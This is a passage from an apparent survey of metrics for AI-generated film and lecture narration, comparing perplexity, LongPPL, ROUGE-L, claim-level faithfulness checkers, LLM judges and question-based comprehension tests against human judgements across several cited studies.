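Ordinary documents have no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues used a strong language model to find the key tokens. The model computes each token's probability twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the most recent part, usually 4,096 tokens. A token counts as key if it is at least 7.4 times more probable with the full text than with the recent part, and its probability with the full text is at least 13.5%. The second condition removes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full text. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens depended strongly on distant text.

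LongPPL is perplexity computed only on the key tokens. The researchers tested it by comparing models' perplexities on 50 government reports with the same models' scores on three long-text benchmarks. A useful perplexity measure should have a correlation close to −1 with those scores, because models with lower perplexity should score higher.

| Benchmark | Ordinary perplexity | LongPPL |
|---|---|---|
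| LongBench | −0.11 | −0.96 |
| LongEval | 0.31 | −0.86 |
| RULER | 0.33 | −0.84 |

This large improvement supports the view that ordinary perplexity fails on long texts mainly because it averages over the wrong tokens. Veličković and colleagues agree that LongPPL is not necessarily affected by the smoothing in their proof, since it averages over far fewer tokens. However, LongPPL does not address the trade-off between confidence and accuracy.

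LongPPL is less suitable for short texts. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips documents with fewer than ten key tokens because their values are sometimes extreme. On the short reasoning texts in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), which compares strategies for step-by-step reasoning, two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, while ordinary perplexity had 0.82. A script for a seven-minute talk is shorter than 4,096 tokens, so with the usual settings it would have no key tokens unless the researcher placed the paper's text before it.

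Even then, LongPPL would not find false statements in a generated script. Suppose that reading the coffee paper raises the model's probability for "fewer" from 0.05 to 0.8 and lowers it for "more" from 0.4 to 0.05. In a correct script, "fewer" is a key token because the paper makes it 16 times more probable. In the false script, the paper makes "more" less probable, so "more" is not a key token and LongPPL leaves it out of the average. LongPPL is designed to test a model on text that is assumed to be correct. To test the script instead, a researcher would have to look for words that become less probable once the model has read the source.

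### When the reference is unfaithful too

ROUGE-L can detect a false statement only by comparing the narration with the human script, which may itself contain claims that the source doesn't support. A study of BBC summaries by Maynez and colleagues shows how common this can be. They collected five summaries of each of 500 articles, four from different systems and one from the BBC. Three trained annotators read each article and marked every part of a summary that the article did not support. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three had marked at least one word in common.

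By this standard, between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries were hallucinated, and so were 77% of the BBC's own. The BBC figure is high because its "summary" is the article's introductory sentence, where journalists often put facts they don't repeat below. Those additions were presumably true, whereas most of the systems' additions were false. Even for the best system, only 35% of summaries were faithful or at least true.

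Maynez and colleagues then compared the annotators' labels with automatic scores. One score came from an entailment classifier, a model that estimates whether one text supports another. The classifier estimated the probability that each summary followed from the article, without using the BBC's summary.

| Score | Rank correlation with faithfulness | Rank correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.16 | 0.11 |
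| BERTScore | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Entailment | 0.43 | 0.26 |

Matching words by their vectors was hardly better than matching their spelling. Using the source helped much more, although a correlation of 0.43 is still only moderate.

Among the summaries of the Goldsmith article, ROUGE-L gave its highest score, 51.9 out of 100, to a faithful one. It gave 37.5 to a summary that calls Goldsmith a former candidate but is otherwise sound, and 36.4 to one that invents a Conservative politician called Zac Goldwin who wants to become Labour's candidate. The last two scores differ by only 1.1 points, although one summary contains a minor error and the other is almost entirely fabricated.

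Selecting for faithfulness can even lower ROUGE-L. When Maynez and colleagues used the entailment classifier to choose the best of the four systems' summaries for each article, the share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9% for the best single system to 31.5%, while ROUGE-L fell from 31.3 to 28.9.

These systems are now old, and current language models invent much less when they summarise a short article. But the mechanism has not changed, and features of narration make it worse. *FEQA*, another study of news summaries from the same period, found that the correlations of ROUGE, BERTScore and entailment models with human faithfulness scores dropped sharply for summaries that used few of the article's own words. A description of a film can reuse only the words in the film's dialogue and on-screen text.

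### Tests with newer models

More recent experiments mostly use answers to questions. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *Faithfulness metric fusion*, asked people to rate answers by Llama 3.1 8B from 1 to 5. Overlap scores, which count matching word sequences, correlated strongly with the ratings for short answers but not for long ones. An LLM judge's scores had a correlation of 0.815 with the ratings for short answers. The raters compared each answer with a reference answer, which they had to accept even when it was out of date, so the test measures agreement with the reference more than faithfulness to a source. That should have favoured overlap scores, so their weaker results on long answers are stronger evidence against using them for narration.

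*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tests the common practice of treating any answer with a ROUGE-L below 0.3 as false. Three people judged 200 answers from a Mistral model to questions that users had typed into Google. ROUGE-L had an F-score of 0.57 against their judgements, compared with 0.83 for an LLM judge based on GPT-4o mini. The researchers chose the answers to include many on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap would be smaller in an ordinary sample. Length also caused errors, because answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below 0.3 whether or not they were right. This follows from the formula, which gives a 100-word answer at most 0.10 against a five-word reference.

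In the same paper, BERTScore agreed with the LLM judge's labels less well than ROUGE-L did, for both models that answered the questions.

The paper also contains some evidence for premise 5. It tests how well a model's perplexity on its own answers identifies mistakes, by measuring how often a wrong answer has a higher perplexity than a right one. Guessing would give 0.50. With the LLM judge deciding which answers were right, the average over three sets of questions was 0.73 for a Llama model and 0.57 for the Mistral model. A model's uncertainty about its own answer can therefore indicate an error, at least when the answer is short. A narration's perplexity is usually computed with an outside model, so it would not contain this information.

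For the Mistral model on the Google questions, perplexity's score for detecting false answers rose from 0.58 to 0.85 when the labels came from ROUGE-L instead of the LLM judge. Perplexity looked like a good detector only because it was tested against another unreliable score. Agreement between the two scores on a narration therefore doesn't confirm either one.

Human labels have a related weakness. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), Zhang, Feng and Zhou examined four collections in which people had labelled whole summaries as faithful or unfaithful. By the usual definition, one false sentence makes a summary unfaithful. They had five language models judge every sentence, then combined the sentence labels using a strict rule, which took the lowest label, and a lenient rule, which took the average. A summary with two supported sentences and one false one got 0 under the strict rule and 0.67 under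 the lenient rule.

The human labels matched the average better than they matched the strict rule for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two. Mistakes by the models could produce this pattern, since one false alarm can change the strict result, so the researchers also checked by hand some summaries that people had labelled faithful although all five models had rejected at least one sentence. Of the 78 rejected sentences they reviewed, 61 were unfaithful.

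People who judge a long script as a whole may therefore miss a false sentence for much the same reason that perplexity fails to detect it. A metric can also match their labels well by averaging over the script, without finding the errors. Maynez and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their annotators marked individual words in one-sentence summaries.

### Checking one claim at a time

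Checking each statement separately avoids this problem. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 for biographies written by language models, splits a text into short claims, each containing one piece of information, and checks whether a trusted source supports each claim. The score is the share of claims that are supported.

Suppose a system narrates the coffee paper like this: "The researchers tested 240 students, and half of them drank coffee first. The coffee drinkers remembered more words, and the difference lasted for a week." The narration makes four claims.

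| Claim | What the paper reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers tested 240 students | 240 students took part | Supported |
| Half of the students drank coffee first | 120 drank coffee and 120 drank water | Supported |
| The coffee drinkers remembered more words | They remembered fewer | Contradicted |
| The difference lasted for a week | There was one test, on the same day | Not in the paper |

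The score is 2/4, or 0.50. It treats the last two claims alike, but a researcher may want to count them separately. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) distinguishes sentences that contradict the source from fabricated ones, and treats contradiction as more serious.

Unlike perplexity and ROUGE-L, this method shows which statements are wrong, and that list is more useful than the final score. The score is again an average, and it gives every claim the same weight. If the system added six true but trivial claims about the students, the score would rise to 8/10, but the narration would still report the main finding backwards.

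The difficult part is checking each claim against the source. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives an example from the transcript of a discussion about airlines. A summary sentence says that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control but that experts disagree. The expert in the discussion disagrees about labour problems but accepts that airlines can't control the weather. Of the sentence's four claims, the claim that experts disagree about the weather is therefore unsupported. A checker has to connect several remarks to find this error, so searching for matching words would not be enough.

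The paper's own checker is a small language model trained on artificial examples of this kind. GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact followed only from two sentences together. Removing one of those sentences left a very similar document that no longer supported the fact, so the small model had to learn to check for both.

On ten collections of human-labelled claims, the best version had a balanced accuracy of 74.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing would get 50%. GPT-4 scored 75.3% and cost more than 400 times as much to run. Splitting sentences into single claims made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and lowered the small model's by 1.4 points. Splitting still helps locate an error within a sentence, but it multiplies the number of checks by two to four.

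These results are from 2024. More recently, Zhang and colleagues compared their five models with a human annotator on 492 sentences. The best, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and the worst, Llama 3.1 8B, on up to 29%. These rates can't be compared with balanced accuracy, because if few sentences were false, a checker that accepted everything would also rarely disagree with the annotator. The strongest models of late 2026 probably do better than any of these.

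An error rate of 10% is a serious problem in a long script. Suppose a talk has 100 sentences, 5 of them false, and the checker misjudges 10% of the true sentences and 10% of the false ones. On average it would flag 4.5 false sentences and 9.5 true ones, so about two thirds of its warnings would be mistaken. Under the strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes the whole script unfaithful, the checker would almost certainly reject a perfect script of the same length. Still, a list of 14 sentences for a person to check is much more useful than a perplexity of 18.04, which doesn't identify which sentences might be false.

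### Omissions, distant scenes and video

A claim checker examines only what a narration states. If the system deleted the last two claims about coffee, the score would rise from 0.50 to 1.00, even though the audience would no longer hear the result of the experiment. A system could also get a perfect score by reading out the first sentence of a document, which, as Maynez and colleagues point out, always follows from the document. They recommend using entailment together with a reference-based score such as ROUGE. A separate measure of coverage is necessary, but it doesn't have to be ROUGE.

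Films often spread the evidence for a claim over several scenes. No single frame of *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* shows that Lisbeth throws the package away because she has seen Mikael with Erika. A checker has to infer her motive from what she sees and does, and from earlier scenes involving the three characters. *MiniCheck* trained its checker on documents that averaged fewer than 200 words, and the paper states that its tests do not require evidence from widely separated passages.

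More context can also cause errors. In *Goblet of Fire*, the man who arrives at the feast as Moody is an impostor, so a checker given the whole film might reject "Moody looks at Harry" as false. A describer should still call him Moody, because the audience doesn't yet know. The checker should therefore use the film only up to the moment being described.

Pronouns also depend on context. "He takes a seat" may be true of one man in the hall and false of another. A program can first replace "he" with a name, but if it picks the wrong man, the checker will assess a claim that isn't in the narration.

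The checkers described here read text, so they suit a talk about a paper, except for claims about its figures. To check a film's narration, researchers have to supply a description of the film in text. They can use a human audio description, but the checker will then reject true details that the describer left out, which is also the main weakness of reference-based scores. They can instead have a video model describe the film, but mistakes in its description will lead to mistakes in the results.

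A video model could also check each claim against the scene. It would need to interpret video more accurately than the model that wrote the narration, or at least make different mistakes. If Qwen 3.5 wrongly detects Moody sitting down when it writes a script, it may make the same mistake when it checks one.

Even for text, findings conflict on how well automatic checking works. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some researchers rate language models as comparable to people at recognising faithful summaries, while others find no significant relation between the models' judgments and people's. The review also cites doubts about whether human evaluations of long summaries are reproducible. Anyone who uses a claim checker on film narration should first have people who have watched the scenes label a sample of individual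 claims as true or false, and then measure how many false ones the checker misses.

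## How well the scores agree with human judgement

The faults described above might matter little if they were rare or cancelled out over many scripts. Few researchers have checked this against human ratings of narration, so the earliest evidence comes from studies of chatbots and short stories.

### Chatbot replies and short stories

Developers of early chatbots often scored a reply by its word overlap with the reply a person had given in the same conversation. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, tested this practice on 20 Twitter conversations and 20 technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five possible replies: one written by a person, one from each of three programs, and one picked at random from elsewhere in the collection. Twenty-five volunteers rated how sensible each reply was from 1 to 5, and the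 researchers excluded two volunteers whose ratings agreed poorly with the others'.

ROUGE-L's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.12 on Twitter and 0.05 on Ubuntu, neither significantly different from zero. The best word-overlap score, a version of BLEU, reached 0.36 on Twitter but only 0.04 on Ubuntu. The test should have been easy, since some replies were sensible and others random. Noise in the ratings doesn't explain the weak correlations, because when the researchers split the volunteers into two random groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95.

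The overlap scores probably agreed poorly with human judgement because many different replies can be good. In one of the paper's examples, a speaker suggests seeing a movie. The human reply rejects the idea and proposes something active, while the program's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing. Both replies make sense but share no content. A narrator describing a film or paper has much less freedom than someone replying in a chat, so overlap scores should do better on narration than on chat replies.

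Stories are closer to narration. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) introduced HANNA, a collection of stories based on 96 writing prompts, with one human story and one story from each of ten systems for every prompt. Three people rated each of the 1,056 stories for relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. The paper compared these ratings with the scores from 72 automatic metrics, leaving out the human stories because their ratings were far above the rest, averaging 3.76 out of 5 against 2.73 for the best system.

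They report Kendall's τ, which converts easily to pairwise accuracy. Without ties, the accuracy is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.25 means that the metric orders 62.5% of pairs correctly. The table gives the highest τ that any of the 72 metrics achieved when comparing stories written for the same prompt.

| Quality | Highest τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.30 | 65% |
| Coherence | 0.25 | 63% |
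| Empathy | 0.24 | 62% |
| Surprise | 0.24 | 62% |
| Engagement | 0.31 | 65% |
| Complexity | 0.43 | 72% |

The metrics did better at ranking the ten systems by their average scores over all the prompts. Most had a τ between 0.4 and 0.7, which corresponds to ranking 70% to 85% of pairs of systems in the same order as the human ratings. ROUGE-W, which rewards unbroken runs of matching words, reached 0.60 for relevance.

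Even the best result for single stories may be due in large part to story length. ROUGE-1 recall, the share of the reference's words that also occur in the story, had a rank correlation of 0.51 with complexity, while story length had a correlation of 0.50. A longer story contains more of the reference's words by chance, and readers are likely to find it more elaborate.

However, noisy ratings make the metrics look worse than they are. The reliability of the coherence ratings was only 0.29, so by the limit that Xiao and colleagues describe, even an error-free metric could have reached a correlation of only about 0.54. The highest linear correlation with coherence for single stories was 0.38, from a simple measure of how often a story repeats three-word sequences. But the raters saw the human story next to each generated one, which may have led them to mark down stories that differed from it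 and so favoured reference-based metrics.

The 72 metrics did not include perplexity, but they did include BARTScore, which is based on the probability a language model gives to one text after reading another. The version that measures how probable the prompt is given the story had a linear correlation of 0.43 with relevance, the highest of any metric. This suggests that probability is more useful when the model also has the source, though a writing prompt is much simpler than a film.

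The best system in HANNA was GPT-2, and *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024) later added stories by newer models because the originals had become dated. In their survey of story evaluation, Yang and Jin similarly report that word-overlap metrics correlate poorly with human ratings, and that metrics based on vectors or probabilities are better but still not very effective for stories. They found that large language models come closest to people's judgements.

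### Five narrations of each film clip

In *Movie101*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested perplexity and several overlap scores on film narration. Ten people ranked five Chinese narrations of each of 30 film clips for accuracy, informativeness and textual quality (fluency and grammar). The table gives each metric's pairwise accuracy against these rankings.

| Metric | Accuracy | Textual quality | Overall |
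|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 43.0% | 45.0% | 45.3% |
| CIDEr | 86.7% | 82.0% | 87.0% |
| METEOR | 87.0% | 82.7% | 87.0% |
| BERTScore | 88.0% | 87.7% | 90.3% |

Perplexity's 45.3% agreement with human judgement was slightly worse than guessing. With only 300 pairs, chance could easily have produced that figure, so it is better read as no agreement than as reversed agreement. The 45.0% for textual quality is the more serious failure, because researchers usually claim that perplexity measures fluency.

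The overlap scores did well mostly because of how the researchers produced the five narrations, so these results contradict the earlier studies less than they seem to. Three narrations came from different systems. The other two were altered copies of the human narration, one with characters' names removed or replaced and the other with different nouns and verbs. The human narration was also the reference, so the altered copies shared most of their words with it and were almost certain to get higher overlap scores than the systems' narrations.

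People also preferred the altered copies, because the systems' narrations were very badly written. One, in the paper's English translation, includes the phrase "the position between time on the stage in the chamber of the observer".

Five narrations form ten pairs. Six of these compare an altered copy with a system's narration, three compare two systems, and one compares the two altered copies. If people and the metric both always rank the copies above the systems' narrations, the metric agrees with people on 60% of the pairs from the six easy comparisons alone. Random guessing on the other four would bring the total to 80%. On this assumption, CIDEr's 87.0% corresponds to about 68% agreement on the other four pairs, and BERTScore's 90.3% to about 76%.

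The assumption about people's preferences seems close to the truth. The paper gives the average human ranks of the three systems' narrations for six clips. If everyone had ranked all three in the bottom places, their ranks would add up to 3 + 4 + 5 = 12, and the actual totals are between 11.5 and 12. In these clips, CIDEr ordered 12 of the 18 pairs of narrations (67%) as people did, and gave its highest score to people's favourite in only two clips. Yue and colleagues included these clips to show the advantages of their own metric, so CIDEr may do better on others, but 67% is close to the 68% estimated from the full results.

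The test also leaves out the hardest comparison for overlap scores, between a false script that keeps most of the reference's wording and an accurate one in different words. The copies with altered verbs are much like the false script about Anna's letter, with "reads" in place of "burns". But the researchers would also have needed an accurate script like the one in which Anna sets fire to an envelope, and none of the systems was good enough to supply one reliably.

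The researchers' own metric, MNScore, had the highest overall accuracy, 92.0%. It is a weighted average: two thirds BERTScore, one sixth a check of character names, and one sixth EMScore, which compares the text with the video frames. On their own, the name check got only 32.3% of pairs right and EMScore 41.3%. Many narrations probably tied at zero on the name check, which would make it look worse than it is. The researchers chose this combination after comparing metrics on the same 30 clips, so its small advantage over BERTScore needs to be confirmed on new clips.

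ROUGE-L was not tested. The altered copies would probably have improved its results too, because replacing a few words leaves most of the longest common subsequence intact.

### Research talks and quiz results

Another way to judge a narration is to measure which questions viewers can answer after hearing it. *VideoAgent* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for videos about research papers. Its benchmark, SciVidEval, consists of 50 papers on artificial intelligence and the talks their authors recorded for conferences.

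The researchers transcribed each video's narration with speech recognition and corrected the transcripts with a language model. They used GPT-2 to calculate the narration's perplexity, and compared the narration with the paper to calculate ROUGE-L. An LLM judge rated from 0 to 10 how accurately the narration conveyed the paper's main technical claims. Sixteen graduate students watched videos without knowing which system had made them, then answered four multiple-choice questions per paper, on its motivation, method, results and contributions.

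The table covers the five video sources with both narration scores and student quiz results. VideoAgent is the researchers' own system, and the last three are commercial services.

| Video | Quiz result | ROUGE-L | Perplexity (lower ranks higher) | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' own talks | 90.0% ± 7.5 (1st) | 0.11 (3rd) | 23.93 (4th) | 8.13 (5th) |
| VideoAgent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% ± 5.0 (2nd) | 0.14 (1st) | 18.32 (2nd) | 9.70 (1st) |
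| NotebookLM | 86.0% ± 4.0 (3rd) | 0.07 (4th) | 16.67 (1st) | 8.76 (3rd) |
| LunWenShuo | 79.5% ± 5.5 (4th) | 0.12 (2nd) | 22.76 (3rd) | 8.60 (4th) |
| Pictory | 74.0% ± 4.5 (5th) | 0.06 (5th) | 25.68 (5th) | 9.00 (2nd) |

The authors' narration scored worse than VideoAgent's on all three measures, but students did about as well on the quiz after the authors' talks, or slightly better. The rank correlation with the quiz results is 0.5 for ROUGE-L, 0.3 for perplexity and −0.3 for the judge. The squared rank differences add up to 10, 14 and 26 respectively, so the ROUGE-L correlation, for example, is 1 − 60/120.

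None of these correlations is reliable. Of the 120 possible orders of five items, 27 give a correlation of 0.5 or more, so a random ranking would match or beat ROUGE-L's result 22.5% of the time. The error ranges of the top three quiz results also overlap. Trying every possible order of those three gives correlations from 0.1 to 0.7 for ROUGE-L, from 0.3 to 0.9 for perplexity and from −0.5 to 0.3 for the judge. These data therefore can't establish whether ROUGE-L or perplexity agrees better with the quiz.

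The correlations depend most on where the human authors rank. Without the authors' talks, ROUGE-L and perplexity each have a correlation of 0.8 with the quiz results of the remaining four systems, and the judge has 0.4. In this small sample, the two older scores ranked the machines fairly well but ranked the people too low. For perplexity, this fits the evidence that language models predict human text less accurately. The authors were also speaking aloud, so any remaining hesitations or transcription errors would have raised the perplexity further.

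The quiz covers the whole video, including the slides. Pictory's narration got the second-highest rating from the judge, but the video's pictures did not match the figures in the papers, which may be why students did so badly on the quiz. Pictory's pictures could therefore make the judge seem less accurate than it was. But leaving out Pictory raises the judge's correlation only to −0.2, because the judge also rated the authors' talks last.

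ROUGE-L here compares the talk with the paper rather than with a human script, so it measures how much of the paper's wording the talk keeps. The paper itself would score 1.00. Because a talk is much shorter than a paper, even the highest score it could get is low. An author who explains an equation in everyday language loses points that a system gains by reading out a sentence from the abstract. The result is therefore weak evidence about ROUGE-L's value when the reference is another talk.

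GPT-4o also took the quiz. Its results for the five kinds of video had a rank correlation of 0.7 with the students', but it was less sensitive to differences between videos. It answered 97.0% of the questions correctly both after the authors' talks and after videos from PresentAgent, an open-source system for which the paper gives no narration scores. The students answered 90.0% correctly after the talks and 75.0% after the PresentAgent videos.

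Perplexity also doesn't account for the audience. VideoAgent can write for different audiences, and Liang and colleagues compared five of its styles. The style with the lowest perplexity explains the paper to a thirteen-year-old, using simple language and analogies. In a simulation of audience reactions, students gave that style 8.2 out of 10, but researchers and experts preferred a more structured style based on five key questions, which they gave 8.7 and 8.6. Real audiences might react differently, but a developer who chose the style with the lowest perplexity would give every audience the explanation written for a thirteen-year-old.

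### Film scripts rated by a language model

The study of Chinese film scripts has more texts but no human ratings. Cao and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with ratings from the language model DeepSeek-Reasoner for 157 continuations by GPT-5.2 and 146 by Qwen-Max. The correlation was 0.08 for GPT-5.2 and 0.03 for Qwen-Max, so ROUGE-L accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ratings within each set.

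The difference was especially large for one pair of continuations of *Farewell My Concubine*, a melancholy film about two opera performers. Qwen-Max's version had a ROUGE-L of 0.203 and GPT-5.2's had 0.153, but the judge gave Qwen-Max's version 25 points out of 100 and GPT-5.2's 72. According to the researchers, GPT-5.2 kept to the script's format and developed the difficult relationship between the two main characters, while Qwen-Max marked the dialogue inconsistently and added lighter elements that didn't suit the film.

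Cao and colleagues call this rating "overall quality", but it measures similarity to the real second half, so an original and well-written ending could get a low rating. The correlations are therefore stronger evidence against premise 3 than against ROUGE-L as a measure of quality. LLM judges also have biases, and the researchers list the lack of ratings by professional screenwriters as a limitation.

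Despite these results, ROUGE-L has the largest weight in the combined score, which is 40% ROUGE-L, 30% similarity of format and 30% the judge's rating. But this weight has little effect, because ROUGE-L varies so little from script to script. The difference in ROUGE-L between the two systems changes the combined score by only 0.005, while the differences in format and the judge's rating each change it by more than 0.05.

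### Why agreement falls when every script is good

A metric can agree well with people on one set of texts and badly on another, even if its errors are the same size. Suppose that a metric's score is equal to a script's quality plus a random error. If s is the standard deviation of quality among the scripts and e is the standard deviation of the error, the correlation between the score and quality is:

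r = s / √(s² + e²)

If the scripts range from excellent to gibberish, and the standard deviations of their quality (s) and of the metric's errors (e) are both 1, the correlation is 0.71. If a researcher then keeps only the good scripts, so that s falls to 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.24. The metric hasn't changed, but the differences in quality are now small compared with its errors.

Wide variation in quality helps explain why the overlap scores did so well on Movie101, where the texts ranged from near-copies of professional narration to barely readable text. It cannot be the only factor, because the chatbot replies also varied widely in quality and ROUGE-L still failed on them.

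Oliva and colleagues cite several studies that found this pattern in other kinds of text. Novikova and colleagues found in 2017 that overlap metrics could be used to identify poor systems but did not reliably separate medium-quality from high-quality output. In 2020, Mathur and colleagues found that translation metrics matched human judgements less closely when only the best systems were compared. Peyrard reported in 2019 that different versions of ROUGE gave conflicting results more often for highly rated summaries than for others.

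The results from HANNA are less consistent. Chhun and colleagues recalculated the correlations using only the best nine systems, then the best eight, and so on down to four. For four of the six qualities, the correlations fell and then rose again. The rise may be due to chance, because a correlation based on four systems can change a lot if two of them swap ranks. For relevance, the correlations rose as the weaker systems were removed.

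A narrow range of quality can push a correlation towards zero but can't make it negative. The correlation is negative only when the metric tends to give worse texts higher scores, which can happen when a system writes better than the people who supplied the references. Oliva and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Goyal, Li and Durrett in which people preferred GPT-3's news summaries but reference-based metrics ranked the systems the opposite way. Casola and colleagues' results for four newer language models fit the same explanation.

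Better references can partly solve this. In another study that Oliva and colleagues cite, replacing the original reference summaries with ones by freelance writers improved the correlation between ROUGE-L and human ratings of faithfulness. For AD, professional scripts are still much better than the output of the systems tested in *REFRAMED*, so similarity to them should remain more useful than similarity to a hastily written news summary. It will probably become less useful as the systems improve.

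### Ranking systems and ranking single scripts

In nearly all these studies, a metric is better at comparing systems than at comparing individual texts. A single generated script may get a low ROUGE-L because the describer happened to choose unusual words. When scores are averaged over 100 scripts, such accidents affect all the systems about equally, and the error in each average is about a tenth of the error for one script.

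In the film scripts, Qwen-Max should have the higher ROUGE-L in about two out of three pairs. If the differences between matched scripts follow a normal distribution, it has the higher average about 96% of the time over 16 pairs, and is almost certain to have it over all 144.

Averaging scores over more samples makes the ranking of systems more consistent without making it correct. If ROUGE-L systematically favours a system that reuses common phrases, a larger sample makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

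Liu and colleagues found the same problem with a metric that averages the vectors of all the words in a reply. On the Ubuntu chats, its correlation with the volunteers' ratings of single replies was −0.14, not significantly different from zero. Yet it gave one program an average score of 0.58 and another 0.13, each with a margin of error of only 0.003, and a researcher could have mistaken that gap for evidence that the metric recognised good replies.

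A metric can also correlate well with human ratings across many systems and still misjudge particular pairs of them. Chhun and colleagues compared systems in pairs and checked whether each metric agreed with human ratings about which system was significantly better, or whether there was no clear difference. DepthScore and BaryScore, two metrics based on word vectors, were among the best at ranking all ten systems but did very poorly on this test. The pairwise test is more relevant to a developer who wants to know whether a new version of a narration system is better than the old one, because that comparison involves only two systems.

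## Comprehension tests: what can be answered from the narration

A comprehension test measures what a narration conveys, whereas ROUGE-L and perplexity depend on its wording. In the test, someone answers questions about the source from the narration. A listener asked what Anna did with the letter can answer correctly from the paraphrase but not from the false script. Paraphrasing therefore doesn't lower the score, while false statements and omissions lower it only if a question covers the detail. If a script invents a gun in the drawer and no question is about the gun, the score doesn't change.

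The students who watched research talks took a quiz of this kind. For films, researchers usually have a language model answer the questions instead of a person, because testing every new system on people would be slow and expensive.

### Visual questions and plot questions

Kala and colleagues, who compared two human tracks for 17 films, also built ADQA, a multiple-choice test for audio description. It covers 98 films from the CMD-AD collection and 10 from another called MAD-eval, divided into segments of about two minutes. The test works as follows:

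1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes visual questions from one human AD track. In a scene from *Liar Liar*, the describer mentions a breeze fluttering the curtains, so one question asks what happens to the curtains.
2. The same model writes plot questions from a short summary of the segment. In this scene a boy called Max wishes that his father couldn't lie for a day, and a question asks whose wish made the father tell the truth.
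3. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, receives the questions, the film's dialogue and the script under test. It picks one of five options, explains its choice and states whether the explanation rests on the text it received.
4. The script gets credit only if the answer is right and rests on that text.

A second describer wrote of the same moment in *Liar Liar*: "A breeze blows through the window, jostling curtains and streamers." Its ROUGE-L with the first describer's "The breeze flutters the curtains" is only 0.40, but the answering model chose the right option from it. Questions can also be answered correctly despite some transcription errors. The *Back to the Future* transcript turns Biff into "The young Beth", but the model still correctly answered how many companions Biff has, because "Beth" leaves with three cronies.

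Even a professional script won't answer every question, and the dialogue alone answers some. Kala and colleagues therefore report how much of the gap between dialogue and human narration a system closes:

Accuracy ratio = (system − dialogue only) / (human − dialogue only)

On the visual questions for CMD-AD, the model scored 9.8% with dialogue only, 14.7% when it also had narration from Han and colleagues' system, AutoAD III, and 30.2% when it had a second human track instead. AutoAD III's narration therefore added 4.9 points, 24% of the 20.4 points added by the human track.

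### Narration that lowers the score

The table gives the MAD-eval results, ordered by CIDEr. UniAD, DistinctAD and AutoAD III were trained on human descriptions, AutoAD-Zero uses existing models without extra training, and NarrAD also uses the film's screenplay.

| Narration added to the dialogue | CIDEr | Visual questions | Plot questions | Plot accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 11.8% | 50.3% | 0% |
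| UniAD | 28.2 | 15.8% | 44.0% | −37.0% |
| DistinctAD | 27.3 | 13.5% | 37.8% | −73.3% |
| NarrAD | 26.4 | 22.3% | 52.4% | 12.3% |
| AutoAD III | 24.0 | 14.5% | 43.7% | −38.7% |
| AutoAD-Zero | 22.4 | 13.9% | 44.4% | −34.6% |
| First human track | | | 69.5% | 112% |
| Second human track | | 58.9% | 65.2% | 87.4% |

UniAD has the highest CIDEr, but the model answered fewer plot questions with UniAD's narration than with dialogue alone. Only NarrAD's narration helped the model answer plot questions, and NarrAD ranks third by CIDEr. The rank correlation between CIDEr and the plot results is −0.3, though with five systems that could easily be due to chance. LLM-AD-Eval, which compares meaning rather than word sequences, ranked NarrAD first.

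The ratios make the differences look larger than they are. The two human tracks average 67.35% on the plot questions, only about 17 points above dialogue alone, so each point of accuracy changes the ratio by almost 6 points. NarrAD's 12.3% is a gain of 2.1 points in a single run, which a second run might not reproduce. UniAD's loss of 6.3 points is stronger evidence, although some of its output was missing.

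Machine narration can also improve results. On CMD-AD, the narrations from AutoAD III, UniAD and AutoAD-Zero all raised the plot result from 59.1% to between 63.2% and 63.5%. Their CIDEr scores ranged from 17.7 to 25.0, so CIDEr clearly separated systems that helped the answering model about equally.

Kala and colleagues also tested paragraph-length descriptions from Qwen2-VL, a general video model that did not keep to the length limits. These gave the best machine result on CMD-AD's visual questions, 17.1%, and the worst on its plot questions, 51.5%. The researchers suggest that so much detail may make the story harder to follow. In shorter scripts, errors may have the same effect. For example, a script that calls Moody "Filch" puts the wrong man in a conversation that the dialogue conveys correctly. A blind listener might ignore narration that contradicts the dialogue, or might trust the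 narration and misunderstand the plot. A language model's answers can't show which of these a listener would do.

### The right information at the right time

Qwen2-VL's long paragraphs could do well on the visual questions because ADQA doesn't check whether a script fits between the lines of dialogue. Kala and colleagues considered limiting a script's length to what a narrator could say in those gaps, but feared that developers would then fill every silence.

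Timing can decide whether a description is useful. An accessibility consultant who reviewed sample descriptions for *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (2026) often found accurate ones made unusable by poor delivery, such as narration over essential dialogue. Lectures leave even less room for description than films do. In the recordings that *AD4EDU* covers, the median pause available for a description was half a second, and nine in ten were no longer than 1.6 seconds, enough for about five words at a professional describer's pace. ROUGE-L does not measure timing, so a script with the describer's exact words would score 1.00 even if the narrator spoke them all 30 seconds late.

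In *REFRAMED*, Sterner and colleagues use two question-based scores, one of which includes timing. QEval is the share of questions that a language model answers correctly from a script. QEval-T also requires the script to give the information at about the right moment, which a program checks in three steps:

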